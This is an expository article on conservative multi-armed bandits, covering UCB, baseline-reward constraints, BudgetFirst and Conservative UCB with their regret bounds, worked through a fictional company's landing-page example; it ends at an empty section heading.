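# Online learning that must keep a fraction of a baseline policy's performance

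## Why learning online can harm performance, and how bandit algorithms work

Conservative bandits are learning algorithms for organisations that already have an acceptable way of making a repeated decision, called the baseline policy, and want to find a better one without losing much in the search. The algorithm tries alternatives, observes the results and moves towards the good ones, but at every moment its total reward must stay above a fixed share of what the baseline policy would have produced. These algorithms are a type of multi-armed bandit, a field of statistics and machine learning that studies repeated choice under uncertainty.

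*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a small reward from every click on its landing page. Its best engineers designed the current page over several years. The manager suspects that another page would earn far more and wants to use a bandit algorithm to find it, but the company needs its cash and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of revenue at any time. Standard bandit algorithms experiment heavily at the start, which could breach that limit, but without experiments the company would never find the better page. Wu and colleagues describe the same problem in dialogue systems, educational games and factory production, where departing from established practice may do harm well before it does any good.

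### The bandit protocol

The name "bandit" comes from a gambler in front of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) presents the basic model, which has K actions, or arms, and T rounds. In each round t, the learner picks one arm a_t and receives a reward. Each arm a has a fixed mean reward μ(a), which the learner does not know, and the reward received is this mean plus random noise. For Zonlex, a round is a visit, an arm is a version of the page, and the reward is the money the visit brings in.

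The learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. For example, showing a visitor page B does not reveal what that visitor would have done on page A. This restriction, called bandit feedback, makes experiments necessary. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) illustrates this with a small example. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. Suppose a learner tries each arm once and then always plays the one with the higher observed average. With probability 1/4, it sees a reward of 0 from arm 2. It then plays arm 1 forever and cannot correct the mistake, because it never observes arm 2 again.

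The usual measure of a learner's losses is regret. Write μ* for the mean reward of the best arm. The regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T·μ* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

the reward that the learner gave up, on average, by not playing the best arm every time. The formula uses the means of the chosen arms and leaves out the noise in the rewards. Wu and colleagues, who call this version pseudo-regret, prefer it for high-probability statements because it captures the risk of exploring without being swamped by the randomness of the rewards themselves. R(T) is still a random number, since the choice of arms depends on the noisy rewards seen earlier, and its average over that randomness is the expected regret. An algorithm learns, in the sense of this theory, if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

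Often the learner also has information about the case at hand before it chooses, called the context. For a web page, the context might include the visitor's location and whether the visitor is using a phone. A feature vector is a list of numbers that describes the context and a candidate action together. It lets the learner apply what it observed with one visitor and page to similar visitors and pages. Foster and Rakhlin list documented deployments of one family of contextual bandit algorithms at Uber, Adyen and Expedia.

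### Noise and confidence intervals

To avoid the trap of the two-arm example, a learner has to keep track of how uncertain each average is. That takes an assumption about the noise. The common one is that the noise is sub-Gaussian: large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution of a given scale σ. Formally, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, require of the noise η that

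E[exp(ζη)] ≤ exp(ζ²σ²/2) for every real number ζ,

whatever happened in earlier rounds. The condition forces the noise to have mean zero and variance at most σ². Normal noise with standard deviation σ meets it exactly, and a reward that always lies between 0 and 1 meets it with σ = 1/2. Revenue dominated by a few enormous orders may not meet it for any useful σ.

Under this assumption the average of n independent rewards from one arm exceeds the true mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−nε²/2σ²), and the same bound holds for errors in the other direction. Call the probability of error that one is willing to accept δ, the failure probability. Lecture notes from the University of Washington turn the bound into a sample size: 2σ²·log(1/δ)/ε² observations are enough for accuracy ε, where log is the natural logarithm. Solved for ε instead, the same formula gives the half-width of a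 confidence interval,

σ·√(2·log(1/δ)/n).

Halving the width takes four times the data. Demanding more certainty is much cheaper, because δ enters only through a logarithm.

A learner uses its intervals in every round, so they must all be correct at once, for every arm and at all times. The standard approach is to make each interval so reliable that the sum of all the failure probabilities is small. For rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins uses the half-width √(2·log T/n), where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times the learner has played the arm. The chance that any interval ever misses its true mean is then at most 2/T², which is two in a hundred million for 10,000 rounds. However, n depends on the rewards the learner saw, and the simple bound assumes that n is fixed. Slivkins handles this by imagining that each arm's rewards are written on a tape in advance and that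 the j-th play of the arm reads the j-th cell. The bound holds for the first j cells for every fixed j, so it also holds for whichever j the learner reaches.

### The upper-confidence-bound rule

The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule tries each arm once, then always plays the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. This principle is called optimism in the face of uncertainty, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985. An arm's upper end can be high because its average reward is high, which makes it worth playing for the reward, or because its interval is wide, which makes it worth playing for the information.

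For example, suppose page A, the current one, brings in an average of 50 cents per visit, and page B, the untested one, brings in 30 cents. No visit brings in more than a dollar, and the plan runs for 10,000 visits. After n visits to a page, Slivkins's half-width, √(2·log 10,000/n), is about 4.29/√n dollars. To exclude the effect of luck, this example assumes that the observed averages always equal the true means.

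After 99 visits the rule has shown page A 65 times and page B 34 times. The upper end for A is 0.50 + 0.53 = 1.03 dollars; for B it is 0.30 + 0.74 = 1.04 dollars. So the hundredth visitor gets page B, although its average is 20 cents lower. Both upper ends lie above the one-dollar maximum, which shows how little 99 visits have settled. The whole run goes like this:

| Visits so far | Visits sent to page B | Revenue lost against showing only page A |
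|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 20% |
| 100 | 35 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 153 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 311 | 1% |

Over the full period, the experiment costs about 62 dollars out of 5,000, a modest price for finding out whether page B is any good. But until roughly visit 330, total revenue stays more than 10% below what page A would have brought in, and a company in Zonlex's position would have stopped the trial by then.

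The rule keeps trying a poor arm until that arm's interval is narrow enough to rule it out, which causes losses early on but limits them in the long run. Suppose that all intervals contain their true means, and let Δ be the gap between the best arm's mean and a poor arm's mean. The best arm's upper end is then at least μ*. The poor arm's average exceeds its mean by at most one half-width, so its upper end exceeds its mean by at most two. The rule can therefore choose the poor arm only while two half-widths are at least Δ, which is no longer true after more than 8·log T/Δ² plays of that arm. In the example, this caps page B at 1,842 visits. The cap is well above the 311 visits in the run without luck because it allows for averages that are off by a full half-width. The cap grows only with the logarithm of T, so the average loss per round approaches zero as T grows. Chen and colleagues prove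 that the expected regret of UCB is at most of order √(KT) up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the gaps, and that no algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case.

The poor plays occur mostly at the start, when all the intervals are wide, so differences between the averages hardly matter and UCB plays the arms almost equally often. The same pattern appears beyond UCB. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) gives lower bounds for general bandit problems under which regret grows almost in proportion to time in an initial phase, when the learner draws the arms nearly uniformly. Regret grows logarithmically only in a final phase, after the data have made the differences between arms clear. The initial phase is longer when there are more untested arms. In the simulations of *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), where learners received comparisons between items instead of numerical rewards,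 one unconstrained algorithm broke a limit on losses relative to a baseline in all but the loosest setting, and another broke it in every setting.

Low regret therefore does not guarantee that a company stays within its cash limit. Regret is also measured against the best arm, which the company does not know, while the company's limit is measured against the page it already has.

### Learning from old data instead

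A company with years of records can avoid experiments that harm performance by training a new policy on those records and deploying it only if it looks at least as good as the old one. Researchers call this safe policy improvement. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) defines the task as using a fixed dataset, with no access to the real environment, to train a policy guaranteed to do at least as well as the baseline policy that collected the data. The paper's method copies the baseline wherever the data leave too much uncertainty.

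Optimism is the wrong approach with a fixed dataset, because no later observation will correct an overestimate. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the data contain one observation of an arm with mean 0 and any number of observations of an arm with mean 1, with normal noise with standard deviation 1. A learner that picks the arm with the higher average picks the worse arm at least 7.5% of the time, however large the dataset is. Ranking arms by the lower end of their confidence intervals fixes this, because an arm with few observations then needs a very high average to be selected.

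Training on old records costs no revenue, and the only risk arises when the new policy goes live. But the records cover only what the company has already tried. In the analysis of Chen and colleagues, the error of the pessimistic choice depends on how often the best arm appears in the data, and the records contain no information about a page that no visitor has seen. An online learner can collect the missing observations, but it loses revenue while it learns. Kazerouni and colleagues stress that a reasonable online algorithm will eventually find a good policy but gives no guarantee for the policies it uses before then, especially at the start. A manager who watches the losses mount may switch the algorithm off before it finds a good policy. Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, therefore uses the upper end of the interval to choose a candidate and the lower end to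 check whether trying it would still keep the required fraction of the baseline's performance.

### Why small tests and fixed trial periods fall short

Internet companies commonly run A/B tests, in which a small part of the traffic sees the new version for some time. If Zonlex shows new pages to one visitor in ten, spread evenly, it cannot lose more than 10% of its expected revenue, since a page cannot earn less than zero. The test is safe in that sense, but it is slow. Suppose a new page earns 52 cents per visit and the current one earns 50. To estimate the new page's mean to within one cent, with a failure probability of 5% in each direction, the formula above requires about 15,000 visits to that page, or 150,000 visits in all at a tenth of the traffic. Testing ten candidate pages takes ten times as many visits.

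The fixed tenth also uses the allowance poorly. A page that earns 30 cents instead of 50 loses 40% on each visit, so Zonlex could send it a quarter of all visitors and still lose only 10% overall. A page that turns out better than the current one builds up a surplus that could pay for further trials, but a test with a fixed share of traffic doesn't use it. Someone also has to decide when to end the test. Wu and colleagues raise the same problem with best-arm identification, the branch of bandit theory that looks for the best arm as quickly as possible. They point out that when the two leading options are close, it may take too long to be certain which is better, and stopping early gives up some of the possible improvement.

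A fixed exploration period applied to all the traffic is quicker but riskier. The learner tries each arm N times, then commits to the one with the best average. Slivkins calls its performance during the exploration phase "just *terrible*". For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the N that Slivkins derives is about 970. With the 50-cent and 30-cent pages, the company would earn 20% less than usual for more than 1,900 visits, whereas UCB had cut the shortfall to 14% after the first hundred. The long-run guarantee is also weaker, with regret of order T^(2/3) instead of √T, because the length of the trial does not depend on its results.

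The company could also reverse the order and show only the current page until it has earned enough to cover any loss that later experiments might cause. Zonlex, which plans five years ahead, could do this and stay within its limit. But it would learn nothing while it waited. Wu and colleagues show that a learner that starts exploring as soon as its earnings allow can stay within the same limit with much less regret.

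## What the baseline constraint requires and permits

Zonlex's limit, never to fall more than 10% behind the current page, becomes a condition on sums of mean rewards. Let a_s be the action that the learner plays in round s, b_s the action that the baseline policy would have played, and μ the mean reward of an action in that round. For an allowed loss α between 0 and 1, the baseline constraint requires

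μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α)·[μ(b₁) + … + μ(b_t)] for every round t.

If the baseline policy always plays the same default arm, with mean reward μ₀, the right-hand side of the constraint is (1 − α)·μ₀·t. For Zonlex, α = 0.1.

The constraint is demanding because it must hold at every round t. Suppose the default arm has mean 0.5, and over 10,000 rounds a learner plays an arm of mean 0.4 for the first 1,000 and an arm of mean 0.6 after that. It finishes 16% ahead of the baseline, but at round 1,000 it is 20% behind, which violates the constraint if α is below 0.2. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) also studies a looser version that checks the total only at fixed rounds. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) uses a stricter one, in which every action must reach (1 − α) times the baseline.

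The formula uses mean rewards, so noise in the rewards cannot by itself violate the constraint. A company that cares about the cash it actually receives needs a stronger guarantee that covers the noisy rewards. The sum on the left is still random, as regret is, so algorithms guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds in every round.

Wu and colleagues also consider a weaker constraint, which must hold only on average over possible runs. With α = 0.1, a learner could satisfy it by matching the baseline in nine runs out of ten and earning nothing in the other. The high-probability constraint implies the average one if its allowed loss, α′, is set slightly below α. If rewards are never negative and the high-probability constraint holds with probability 1 − δ, the learner earns on average at least (1 − δ)(1 − α′) of the baseline's total. This fraction equals 1 − α when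 α′ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ). For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, α′ is about 0.0999.

### The budget

The budget after t rounds is the difference between the two sides of the constraint:

Z_t = [μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_t)] − (1 − α)·[μ(b₁) + … + μ(b_t)].

The constraint holds as long as the budget Z_t is never negative. With a default arm of mean 0.5 and α = 0.1, the learner has to average at least 0.45 per round. Playing the default arm adds 0.05 to the budget, an arm of mean 0.6 adds 0.15, and an arm of mean 0.4 takes away 0.05. The budget starts at zero, so the learner cannot play the 0.4 arm first. One round of the default arm adds enough for one round of the 0.4 arm, and one round of the 0.6 arm adds enough for three. An arm of mean 0 takes away 0.45, as much as nine rounds of the default arm add. Arms with means between 0.45 and 0.5 are worse than the default arm but still add to the budget.

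Now suppose the learner alternates between the default arm and the 0.4 arm forever. The budget alternates between 0.05 and 0 and never becomes negative, so the constraint allows the company to lose 10% of its revenue permanently. Against the 0.6 arm, the regret averages 0.15 per round, or 1,500 after 10,000 rounds. Playing only the default arm would reduce the regret to 1,000, but the learner would still never discover the 0.6 arm.

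Only a bound on regret rules out both kinds of behaviour. If regret grows more slowly than T, the percentage loss against the baseline disappears in the long run, since the best arm is at least as good as the baseline. Conservative algorithms also need the baseline constraint to prevent the heavy early losses of the UCB rule.

### Percentages depend on where zero lies

Regret depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward leaves it unchanged. The budget does change. Adding c to every reward raises the learner's side of the constraint by c per round and the baseline's side by only (1 − α)c, so every play of every arm adds αc more to the budget than before. In the example:

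| Arm | Change in budget per play | After adding 1 to every reward | After subtracting 0.4 from every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default arm, mean 0.5 | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Arm of mean 0.4 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| Arm of mean 0.6 | +0.15 | +0.25 | +0.11 |

Adding 1 to every reward makes the 0.4 arm safe in every round. Subtracting 0.4 instead means that nine default rounds are needed to offset each play of that arm. Changing units, say from dollars to cents, makes no difference because it multiplies both sides of the constraint by the same number.

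The loss that α permits depends on where zero reward is set, which for a company can be the choice between measuring revenue and measuring profit. Suppose the current page brings in 50 cents per visit and each visit costs 40 cents to serve. Limiting the loss to 10% of revenue permits a loss of 5 cents per visit, which is half the profit. Limiting it to 10% of profit permits a loss of 1 cent. Pairwise comparisons do not determine a zero, because adding a constant to every item's utility leaves every comparison unchanged. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* therefore puts its constraint on a score that depends only on differences in utility.

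A baseline close to zero leaves hardly any room to explore. Each default round adds αμ₀ to the budget, so a default page that earns 1 cent per visit adds a tenth of a cent. A new page that loses 10 cents per visit uses up 10.9 cents of budget, as much as 109 visits to the default page add. If the baseline makes a loss, even the baseline policy violates the constraint, because 90% of a loss is a smaller loss.

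The problem is less severe when rewards cannot be negative. A play of even the worst possible arm then falls short of the required reward by at most (1 − α)μ₀, and with α = 0.1, nine default rounds always make up for it, however small μ₀ is. But the learner may have trouble trying other arms more often than one round in ten, because it can count on an arm's past rewards only once the lower end of the arm's confidence interval is above zero. With the half-width √(2·log T/n) and T = 10,000, an arm whose mean is 0.01 needs about 184,000 plays to reach that point, far more than the total number of rounds. Kazerouni and colleagues and Garcelon and colleagues both assume that the baseline's mean reward always stays above some positive minimum. In the regret bound of Garcelon and colleagues, the regret added by conservatism is inversely proportional to the square of the product of α and this minimum,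 up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the minimum makes the added regret about four times as large.

Some applications measure performance by costs to be minimized, such as errors or delays. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) requires the learner's cumulative expected cost to be at most (1 + α) times the baseline's in every round. Switching from rewards to costs changes the quantity that α is a fraction of, which can greatly change how much worse than the baseline the learner may do. Suppose 95% of a hospital's patients recover under its existing treatment policy. If recoveries are the rewards, α = 0.1 lets the recovery rate fall to 85.5%, so the share who do not recover may rise from 5% to 14.5%. If failures to recover are the costs, the same α lets that share rise only to 5.5%.

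The cost version of the constraint is very strict when the baseline is very good. A policy that almost never fails has a cost near zero, so a margin of 10% of that cost permits almost no failures. Deb and colleagues assume a positive lower limit on the baseline's cost and say that it ensures a minimum level of performance. That would be true of a lower limit on reward, but a lower limit on cost means that the baseline must not be too close to perfect.

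### A fixed limit on the total loss

Under the fractional constraint, the permitted loss grows with time. In the example with μ₀ = 0.5, it is 0.05 per round, or 5 after 100 rounds and 500 after 10,000. A company might prefer a fixed limit B on its total loss against the baseline, however long the learner runs. With B = 20, this limit is looser than the fractional constraint at first, since the learner could spend the first 40 rounds on an arm that earns nothing. After round 400, it is increasingly strict by comparison.

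*The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) showed that, under bandit feedback, keeping worst-case regret against one arm below a limit that does not grow with T forces worst-case regret against every other arm to grow in proportion to T. Regret against an arm is T times the arm's mean minus the learner's expected total reward, and the worst case is over all possible means. If an algorithm keeps its worst-case regret against one arm below B, its worst-case regret is at least of order T/B against every other arm and at least of order KT/B against at least one of them, where K is the number of arms.

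A two-arm example shows why, ignoring constant factors. Suppose a new page is either better or worse than the current one by ε. Finding out which takes about 1/ε² visits to the new page. If the page is worse, each visit loses ε, for a total loss of about 1/ε. With a limit of B on this loss, the learner cannot test for differences much smaller than 1/B. If the new page is better by about that much, the learner misses it and forgoes about T/B over T rounds. For B = 20, this is 500 after 10,000 rounds and 50,000 after a million.

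The argument depends on noise, because without it a single visit to an arm would reveal its mean reward. The argument also shows why a fractional constraint adds little regret over a long run. Setting B = αμ₀T turns KT/B into K/(αμ₀), which does not grow with T and equals 20 per arm in the example.

Lattimore also gives an algorithm that achieves this trade-off up to a constant factor. It lowers each arm's upper confidence bound by an amount proportional to the regret allowed against that arm. In a simulation with two arms, it did better than the unmodified algorithm when the favoured arm was better and significantly worse when it was not. Wu and colleagues point out that the algorithm does not satisfy the baseline constraint throughout the run, because it explores too much early on.

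### When the learner can watch the alternatives

The difficulty largely disappears if the learner sees the rewards of all actions in every round. An investor, for example, can hold an index fund and still see the returns of every stock. The learner then loses no information by following the baseline. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, March 2026) presents COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm that uses this feedback to keep the expected total loss relative to any chosen baseline to order log² T over T rounds, even if an adversary sets the rewards.

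COMPASS-Hedge mixes the baseline with Hedge, a standard algorithm that shifts probability towards the actions with the best record. Hedge starts with a small weight. COMPASS-Hedge keeps an estimate R of how far Hedge may fall behind the best fixed action. Once the baseline has fallen more than 2R behind that action while Hedge has stayed within R of it, Hedge must have beaten the baseline by at least R, so COMPASS-Hedge restarts Hedge with double the weight. Each phase that ends this way leaves a gain over the baseline, and the gains from earlier phases roughly offset what the next phase could lose with its larger weight. If Hedge falls more than R behind the best fixed action, COMPASS-Hedge at least doubles R and returns Hedge to a small weight.

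Regret against the best action stays at about √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the adversary's reactions to the learner are limited. It is much smaller when rewards follow a fixed distribution with a single best action. On daily prices of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024, COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to an index fund, while ordinary Hedge fell substantially behind.

Zonlex has only bandit feedback, so it cannot use this method. A similar method works with bandit feedback if the baseline chooses at random and gives every action a probability of at least p. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected loss relative to such a baseline can be kept to at most 1, with regret of about √T/p against the best action. This does not contradict Lattimore, whose favoured baseline is a single arm.

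*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026) extended the idea to actions made of several parts, such as a list of recommended items, where the learner observes the result for each part it selects. The baseline then only has to use every part sometimes. For example, a baseline that alternates between the pair 1 and 2 and the pair 2 and 3 provides enough data to judge the pair 1 and 3, which it never shows. The expected loss against the baseline grows only as log T. If the baseline leaves some part out, a guarantee this strong can force regret of order T/log T against the best action. The new page that Zonlex wants to try is such a missing part. The guarantee also holds only on average over runs at any given time, whereas a conservative bandit can guarantee its constraint at all times together with high probability.

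On its own, a fractional constraint allows regret against the optimal policy to grow in proportion to time, however small α is, because a learner that always plays the default arm satisfies it for any α. That learner's regret in the example is 0.1 per round, which can exceed the regret of order αT that Hu and colleagues object to in the COMPASS-Hedge paper. The main conservative algorithms also come with a regret bound, so the objection does not apply to them. For Conservative UCB, Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds and regret is at most of order √(KT) + K/(αμ₀), up to logarithmic factors. The best arm is at least as good as the baseline, so the loss against the baseline cannot exceed the regret. That loss may grow in proportion to time at first, but in the long run it grows no faster than about √T.

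This is still more than COMPASS-Hedge allows, although the difference appears only after many rounds. Ignoring constants, √T is 100 and log² T is 85 after 10,000 rounds, and they are 1,000 and 191 after a million.

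## Keeping a budget: Conservative UCB and the price of safety

The simplest way to satisfy the baseline constraint is to build up a budget before taking any risk. To see how much reward this sacrifices, suppose the learner has K arms besides the default arm and runs for n rounds, and that playing one arm reveals nothing about the others. All means lie between 0 and 1, and the noise is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1. The learner knows the default arm's mean μ₀, as a company might after using the same page for years.

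### BudgetFirst

Wu and colleagues call the simple strategy BudgetFirst. It plays the default arm for t₀ rounds to build up a budget, then runs ordinary UCB until the end. With high probability, UCB's regret over n rounds stays below some number R of order √(Kn), up to logarithmic factors. UCB's loss against the default arm cannot exceed its regret, and each default round adds αμ₀ to the budget, so t₀ = R/(αμ₀) rounds are enough to cover any later loss.

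Suppose μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, with four new arms and 10,000 rounds. If we ignore constants and logarithms, R is 200, so the saving phase lasts 4,000 rounds. If the best arm has mean 0.6, those rounds add 400 to the regret. Over a million rounds, R rises to 2,000 and the saving phase to 40,000 rounds. In general, if the default arm is worse than the best arm by a fixed amount, saving adds regret of order R/(αμ₀). The constraint then multiplies the regret of plain UCB by about 1/(αμ₀), however long the run is.

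Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, trace this multiplication to an unnecessarily large budget. BudgetFirst saves enough to cover n rounds of regret, but a learner that is finding better arms also earns budget as it goes. Let Δ₀ be the gap between the best arm's mean and μ₀. Each play of the best arm adds Δ₀ + αμ₀ to the budget. If UCB's regret after t rounds is at most C√t, then t rounds of UCB reduce the budget by at most

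C√t − (Δ₀ + αμ₀)·t.

This expression rises to a peak of C²/(4(Δ₀ + αμ₀)) and then falls, so the learner never needs a budget larger than the peak. In the example, C is 2 and Δ₀ is 0.1, so the peak is 6.7. Building up that much takes 134 default rounds, regardless of n.

But the company does not know Δ₀, since it is running the experiment to find out how much better it could do. It could assume the worst case, Δ₀ = 0, which lengthens the saving phase to 400 rounds. That is still far below 4,000, but the length grows with the square of 1/α, and including the constants left out here would increase it considerably.

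### Saving and exploring by turns

Conservative UCB saves only as much as the next experiment requires. In each round t it does the following.

1. For every new arm i, it computes the average reward so far and a confidence interval around it with half-width √(ψ(N_i)/N_i). Here N_i is the number of times it has played the arm, and ψ(s) = 2·log(Ks³/δ). Rewards have non-negative means, so it raises the lower end to 0 if it would otherwise be negative. An arm that it has never played has lower end 0 and an infinite upper end. For the default arm, both ends equal μ₀.
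2. It takes the arm with the highest upper end as its candidate, just as UCB would.
3. It computes a pessimistic estimate ξ_t of what the budget would be after playing the candidate. It adds up the lower ends of the arms played in all earlier rounds, adds the candidate's lower end, and subtracts (1 − α)μ₀t.
4. If ξ_t is at least 0, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the default arm.

The factor s³ makes the failure probabilities of the successive intervals shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, so the algorithm needs no fixed horizon. (Counting errors in both directions, the sum is about 2.4δ and not δ, which a slightly wider interval would correct.)

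In step 3, the algorithm values every past play at the arm's current lower end. Suppose it played an arm 50 times when it knew almost nothing about that arm, and later data raise the lower end from 0 to 0.4. The budget estimate then rises by 20, although nothing about those 50 rounds has changed.

Take μ₀ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and a new arm that the algorithm has never tried. After m default rounds, the estimate for trying the new arm in the next round is

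0.5·m + 0 − 0.45·(m + 1) = 0.05·m − 0.45.

This is negative until m = 9. Nine default rounds build up a surplus of 0.45, which is what one round with zero reward would use up, so exploration begins in round 10. A single noisy reward leaves the new arm's lower confidence bound at 0, so the algorithm needs nine more default rounds before it can try the arm again in round 20. It then explores in rounds 30, 40 and so on, until the lower bound rises above 0.

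How long this takes depends on the noise. Suppose that there is only one new arm, that its mean is 0.6, that δ = 0.01, and that observed averages always equal the true means. The new arm then needs 103 plays before its lower end becomes positive, which at one play in ten takes 1,030 rounds. After that, exploration speeds up:

| Rounds so far | Plays of the new arm | Plays of the default arm |
|---|---|---|
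| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| 2,000 | 465 | 1,535 |
| 10,000 | 8,411 | 1,589 |

The last default round is round 2,243, after which the algorithm always plays the better arm. The 1,589 default rounds add 159 to the regret.

For the first 1,000 rounds, the schedule would be the same even if the new arm were bad. With a mean of 0.4, its 100 plays would lose 10 of the 500 that the default arm would have earned, or 2%. With a mean of 0, they would lose 50, the full 10% permitted. The algorithm cannot yet distinguish these cases from a mean of 0.6, so it spaces out its experiments as if the new arm had a mean of 0. In the run in the table, the true budget after 1,000 rounds is 60, but the safety test counts the new arm's 100 plays as earning nothing. Later algorithms use less pessimistic estimates of past rewards.

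Instead of always playing the default arm in a fallback round, the algorithm could play whichever arm has the highest lower end. If the intervals are valid, this adds at least as much to the budget as the default arm does and causes no more regret. Wu and colleagues recommend it in practice but argue that it improves the regret by at most a constant factor, because the fallback rounds are nearly over once one new arm's lower end has passed μ₀. Playing the most promising arm that passes the safety test would also keep the constraint, but it is less attractive because an arm can pass the test without adding anything to the budget, and the learner might then never build up enough budget to try the others.

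### Why the constraint holds, and how often the algorithm falls back

With probability at least 1 − δ, every confidence interval contains its true mean. The algorithm is then safe because its true budget never becomes negative. The budget starts at zero, grows by αμ₀ whenever the algorithm falls back to the baseline, and is at least ξ_t ≥ 0 whenever the algorithm plays a candidate.

The same event limits the regret. Let L = ψ(n), which grows only with the logarithm of n. With its logarithmic factors written out, the regret bound that Wu and colleagues prove for Conservative UCB is of order

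√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀).

Plain UCB already has regret of order √(nKL). The conservative constraint adds the second term to this regret in Conservative UCB, whereas BudgetFirst multiplies the regret.

To bound the second term, one has to count the default rounds, and the proof does this by looking at the last fallback round, τ. When some new arm is better than the default arm and the intervals are valid, the default arm never has the highest upper end. The algorithm therefore plays it only when the safety test fails. Let D be the number of default rounds before τ, and write ℓ_i for the lower end of arm i in round τ. Rearranging ξ_τ < 0 and dropping the candidate's lower end gives

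αμ₀·D < (1 − α)μ₀ + Σ N_i·[(1 − α)μ₀ − ℓ_i],

where the sum runs over the new arms. On the left is the budget that the default rounds have built up. On the right is the reward required for one more round, plus the budget that the new arms have used up according to the pessimistic estimate.

A valid lower end lies at most two half-widths below the true mean μ_i, so arm i contributes at most

N_i·[(1 − α)μ₀ − μ_i] + 2√(L·N_i).

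If μ_i is above the required (1 − α)μ₀, the first part is negative and its size grows in proportion to N_i, while the second part grows only with the square root. The contribution peaks at L/[μ_i − (1 − α)μ₀], and further plays of the arm then reduce it. If μ_i is below the required mean, each play increases the arm's contribution, but UCB stops choosing the arm after about 4L/Δ_i² plays, where Δ_i is its gap to the best arm. This limits its contribution to about 8L/Δ_i. Both limits depend on n only through L, so the new arms can use up only a small budget even over a very long run. Dividing that budget by αμ₀ gives the number of default rounds.

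In the published form, which keeps the gaps, the regret is at most

Σ (4L/Δ_i + Δ_i) + 2(K + 1)·Δ₀/(αμ₀) + (6L/(αμ₀))·Σ Δ₀/max{Δ_i, Δ₀ − Δ_i}.

The first sum is the ordinary regret of UCB and covers the new arms that are worse than the best arm. The last sum covers all K new arms. The larger of Δ_i and Δ₀ − Δ_i is always at least Δ₀/2, so each term of the last sum is at most 2, which gives the KL/(αμ₀) above. The published proof places the lower end of the confidence interval only one half-width below the true mean. Allowing for two half-widths raises the constant from 6 to 8 but doesn't change the rate.

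These constants are far too large to predict how much regret conservatism adds in a short run. For the single new arm in the table, the published bound on this added regret is about 7,700, compared with 159 in the run without luck. Playing the default arm in all 10,000 rounds would give a regret of only 1,000. Over a million rounds, the bound is about 11,000, while never exploring would give a regret of 100,000, so the bound is informative by then.

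If the learner does not know μ₀, the default arm's mean, it estimates this mean with a confidence interval too and uses the upper end to calculate what the baseline would have earned. This changes the 6 in the published bound to 7. Wu and colleagues also adapt the scheme to rewards set by an adversary, but the bound on the extra regret is then higher.

### When a small α is cheap

If α shrinks as the run gets longer, the regret added by conservatism can become the main part of the total. For α = n^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, this added regret is of order n^a in the worst case. The two terms of the bound are about equal when α = √(K/n)/μ₀, ignoring constants and logarithms. With four new arms and μ₀ = 0.5, this α is 4% for 10,000 rounds and 0.4% for a million. If α is as small as 1/n, the permitted loss over the whole run is at most about the reward of one default round, so the learner can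 hardly experiment.

The extra regret from the constraint can be much smaller, depending on the gaps. A clearly bad arm adds only Δ₀/Δ_i to the last sum, because a few plays are enough to rule it out. If the default arm is 0.01 below the best arm and three other arms are 0.3 below it, those three add 0.1 in total. Wu and colleagues conclude that even a very small α adds little regret when the default arm is nearly optimal and most other arms are clearly worse.

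The formula only partly supports this. The best arm has Δ_i = 0, so its term is Δ₀/Δ₀ = 1, however small Δ₀ is. The bound on the extra regret is therefore at least 6L/(αμ₀), unless the default arm is the best. Bad arms can reduce the factor K to about 1, but they cannot remove the dependence on 1/α.

A tiny α is cheap for a simpler reason when the default arm is nearly optimal: a fallback round never costs more than Δ₀. If Δ₀ = 0.001, even 10,000 fallback rounds lose only 10 in total, whatever α is. The sharper analysis of Yang and colleagues captures part of this effect. They bound the cost of conservatism by

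KΔ₀/(αμ₀·(αμ₀ + Δ₀)),

up to logarithmic factors, without requiring the learner to know Δ₀. This is K/(αμ₀) multiplied by Δ₀/(αμ₀ + Δ₀). With αμ₀ = 0.05, the second factor is 2/3 for a gap of 0.1 and about 1/51 for a gap of 0.001. When α is so small that αμ₀ is far below Δ₀, the factor is close to 1 and the saving disappears.

The bound on Conservative UCB's extra regret also keeps growing slowly with n because of L. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) removes this dependence on n with a different safety test.

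### What no algorithm can avoid

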